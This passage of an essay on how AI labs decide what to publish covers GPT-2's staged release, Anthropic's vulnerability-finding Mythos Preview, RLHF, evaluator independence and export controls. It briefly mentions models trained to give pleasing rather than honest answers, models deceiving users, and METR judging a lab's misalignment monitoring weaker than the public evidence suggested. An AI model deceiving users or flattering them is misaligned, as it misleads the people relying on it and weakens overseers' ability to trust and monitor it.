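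A fault in a lab's own model falls somewhere in between. If the lab runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the fault for everyone at once and then publish it, as a software company would. However, labs can seldom completely remove faults such as weakness to trick questions. If the lab has released the weights, it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

### GPT-2's staged release

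OpenAI tried delayed publication with GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs. In February 2019 it published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security.

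Its critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he argued that their danger was a reason to publish them, so that researchers could build defences. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, made and released their own version of GPT-2 that August to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make withholding the original pointless.

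In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People found the full model's writing only slightly more believable than the half-size version's. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought that wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone.

We can't tell from this whether the delay prevented any harm, because a harmless model would have left the same record. But it did show that withholding the weights gains a lab little time if it publishes the method. Gokaslan and Cohen probably could not have invented GPT-2, but with OpenAI's paper and some computing power they copied it in about six months. Frontier models now cost vastly more to train, yet open-weight models match them after about four months on average, so a lab that withholds weights today may gain no more time than OpenAI did.

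OpenAI lost almost nothing by delaying GPT-2's release, since it was not selling the model, and the delay brought it a lot of publicity. The delay also set a convenient precedent for withholding GPT-3's weights, which OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep private.

### Mythos Preview and the slow work of repair

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says it gave access to 11 large partners, such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had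 similar tools. The developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

Anthropic described only flaws that programmers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but reveals nothing about its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the details in April. Labs could use hashes more widely. A scientist whose employer withheld her result could prove years later that she had it first. She would regain some of the recognition she lost to secrecy, but she would still miss out on the citations.

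Anthropic could not protect the idea itself, because its announcement showed every lab and criminal that an AI model could do this. By then people already knew that the model existed, because Anthropic had exposed some internal documents on 26 March (Tauschek, 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*). Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, so a few months of silence might have achieved little. Nobody knows whether the announcement made rivals hurry, as Ding's model suggests it could.

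Repairing the flaws was much slower than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Open-source maintainers were known to have repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

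The backlog then grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, as Anthropic warned in May.

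This weakens the usual case for publishing software flaws. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days or about 45 days after a repair becomes available, whichever comes first. If AI systems report flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, many will still be unrepaired after 90 days, and publishing on schedule would help attackers. Waiting longer is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw with another lab's model and not report it. More money for maintainers would probably do more good than a different deadline. At the launch, Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for using its model.

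Restricting access to Mythos hurt Anthropic less than it may seem. Anthropic gave up some sales, but the announcement advertised the model, and partners would have to pay for it once their credits ran out. Anthropic also revealed nothing about how it had trained the model. Some competitors could see what Mythos could do, however, because Google and Microsoft were among the partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. In October it launched a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

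### Safety research that also makes models better

A rival that copies a lab's safety research becomes safer, which is a reason to publish it. But some safety research also makes models more useful or cheaper to build, and researchers have argued for years about whether to publish that kind.

Training from human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements about which of two outcomes was better. They hoped it would help make AI do what people want. In March 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Eight months later it released ChatGPT, trained with the same approach, and competitors rushed to build their own chatbots.

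Critics think RLHF research did more to start a race than to make AI safe. They also argue that it trains models to give answers people like, which may not be honest, so developers may believe they have solved a problem they have only hidden. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), arguing that researchers had to try the simplest method before they could learn where it fails. He also thought that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making the change more abrupt when they found out.

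Christiano's second argument depends on whether the world uses the extra warning well, which is hard to judge. The critics' case depends on how long other labs would have taken without the papers. The basic method had been public for five years when ChatGPT appeared, and DeepMind and Anthropic were also training language models on human feedback, so OpenAI's 2022 paper probably saved its rivals months rather than years. That still hurt OpenAI, because the paper described an important part of ChatGPT, its most successful product, before ChatGPT was released.

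Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, raises the same problem in a milder form. Researchers who understood a model's workings could check it for deception, but they might also see how to build a better one. Soares, MIRI's director, wrote in April 2023 that interpretability researchers should become less open if their work began to produce such insights, though he did not think it had yet. That same month, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan suggested that researchers first share work that might improve capabilities with a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely.

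There is little evidence so far that interpretability has sped up AI much. The designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the transformer, tested it on a task based on a mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found inside transformers. But most language models are still transformers.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that we can apply their test to accidents by replacing attackers with developers who would use the research carelessly. By that test, labs should readily publish ways of finding faults in a model, because these teach careful developers a lot without speeding up careless ones much. Labs have more reason to hesitate before publishing techniques that make a model both safer and more capable. A lab is also a poor judge of such techniques, since it can call one safety research when it wants credit and a trade secret when it wants an advantage. If it keeps a useful safety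 technique secret for commercial reasons, rivals may build equally capable models without it.

### Faults that a lab would rather not publish

A lab gains by publishing results that flatter it, such as a high test score or a discovery in biology, and rivals usually can't copy much from them. If it reports that its model deceives users, it may lose customers and draw attention from regulators, even though rivals learn no more from that report. DeepMind's reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons of Gemini fits this pattern. The public would benefit more from hearing about a model's faults than its successes, especially when deciding whether to trust it with something important.

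The word "hazard" can mean a danger to a firm or a danger to others. Bostrom counts it as a hazard when a competitor learns something that weakens a firm's position, even though the firm's customers may be better off. When a lab withholds a result because it is dangerous, we should ask whether the danger is to the lab or to others.

Outside evaluators can partly make up for a lab's reluctance to publish, if they are free to publish themselves. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the labs. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear, but METR says they had no editorial control.

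In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. The next month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

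According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, and that it reviews and approves reports only from firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval of entire reports and said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers when the cuts are large.

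The labs' fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen a lab's code and training data knows far more than a paper would reveal. But another of Reuters' sources said that the secrets labs consider crucial can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things the company can't share publicly, and someone investigating why a model behaves deceptively would want to know how the lab trained it.

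Leaving out evidence can mislead readers. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. But METR had also seen unpublished examples, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

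Anthropic has since given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. METR will publish its results, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations.

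Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed to become public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its main terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits essential to the arrangement.

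These terms seem good because OpenAI can protect its methods but readers will know when something is missing. But many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme breaks Sam Altman's promise to give them the same access as employees.

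Employees can also reveal faults, but their contracts may restrict what they can say. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers in Britain are protesting against a contract clause that bans them for life from criticising the company. They say it could stop them from warning the public about AI risks. Google has dropped such restrictions for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. It told the Washington Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause after people leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

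A ban on criticism does not protect a lab's lead as a promise to keep training methods secret does, because a researcher can point out a fault without revealing a method. British law overrides contract terms that would prevent protected whistleblowing, but it sets strict conditions for going to the press. Few researchers will want to test those conditions in court. The clause may even slow Google down a little if it puts off the researchers the company is struggling to keep.

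### Five rules for publishing

A lab can combine several rules, and each has a different effect on its rivals.

| Rule | Cost to the lab | What rivals gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety findings, hold back training methods | Fewer outside corrections to its methods; some researchers go elsewhere | Safety techniques, and occasionally a hint about capabilities | The lab decides what counts as safety |
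| Embargo | Its scientists may lose credit to someone who publishes first | The method, but later | A fixed delay suits some results much better than others |
| Report in confidence to defenders or a regulator | Staff time, and a regulator may act on the report | Nothing, unless the defenders are also rivals or the report leaks | The public can't see whether anyone acted |
| Structured access, in which approved users work with a model on the lab's servers | Lost sales, and the work of checking users | Approved rivals can test the model | It stops working when someone releases a similar model |
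| Risk review before publication | Every paper takes longer | Whatever the reviewers let through | Reviewers may block papers that only embarrass the lab |

The cost of an embargo is easy to work out in principle. Suppose a rival would need *R* months to find a method on its own and *P* months to copy it from a paper. If the lab publishes after *d* months, it loses

months of lead = *R* − *P* − *d*

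or nothing, if the result is negative. With the earlier figures of seven months alone and four with the paper, publishing at once costs the lab three months, and an embargo of three months removes the cost entirely. DeepMind's six months would be longer than it needed. But if the rival would take two years on its own, publishing at once costs 20 months, and a six-month embargo still costs 14. Embargoes therefore work well for ordinary advances and badly for the rare method that nobody else is close to finding. A lab would do better to set the delay by how near it thinks its rivals are, though it will often guess wrong.

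Delaying publication of a dangerous finding does little good unless defenders use the time. OpenAI spent the nine months before GPT-2's full release studying misuse and detection, and Anthropic gave its partners a head start on repairs. If a lab keeps a finding to itself for six months, attackers will face the same defences as if it had published immediately.

Confidential reporting fits findings that only a few people can act on, such as a flaw in one company's software, and results that a government needs to know about but competitors don't. A 2025 California law required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and let them remove trade secrets from the safety documents they had to publish. If the regulator is competent, this arrangement gives the public some protection while barely reducing the lab's lead. If it isn't, the lab can claim to have disclosed the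 danger even though nothing has changed.

Structured access is the most expensive of the five options for a lab that earns its money by selling its models, and it protects the public only while the lab is ahead. It also leaves the lab, rather than the public, to decide who deserves protection. Anthropic's first partners included many large companies, while a hospital running old software had to wait for the repairs to reach it.

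Risk review could be the most or least useful rule, depending on who does it. At DeepMind, the same approval process seems to have covered strategic methods, unflattering results and papers that might offend competitors. A lab could make its reviews more credible by having one group judge whether a paper would help someone do harm and another judge whether it would help a rival, and by recording which reason it acted on. This would delay each paper by a few days, but it would make it much harder to withhold an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

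On this evidence, a lab has little to lose by publishing methods for detecting faults as soon as they work, and faults in its own models as soon as it has done what it can to correct them. When it finds faults in other people's software, it should tell the makers first and publish once they have fixed them, with a deadline that allows for their existing repair work. The hardest results to decide on are large advances in training that also make models more dangerous. The public may want these kept secret for safety and the lab for competitive advantage, and outsiders will find it hard to check the lab's motives.

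### Export controls

Governments also affect the choice. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Open-source exports would also go through a simpler licensing process. The draft would control running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

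If the draft becomes law, a Chinese lab could find it easier to publish a method than to license it privately to one foreign partner. That makes some sense, because a government can't take back a method once it is public, and American export rules have long excluded published research for the same reason. But it would push labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba towards publishing in full, even when sharing with a few vetted users would be safer. Even the simpler licence would let officials stop a release, so Chinese labs may also lose some of their current freedom to publish.

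Governments can control closed models more easily than open ones, as the American restrictions on two of Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A lab that fears such restrictions has a reason to release its weights early, even if doing so is unsafe or won't speed up its own research.
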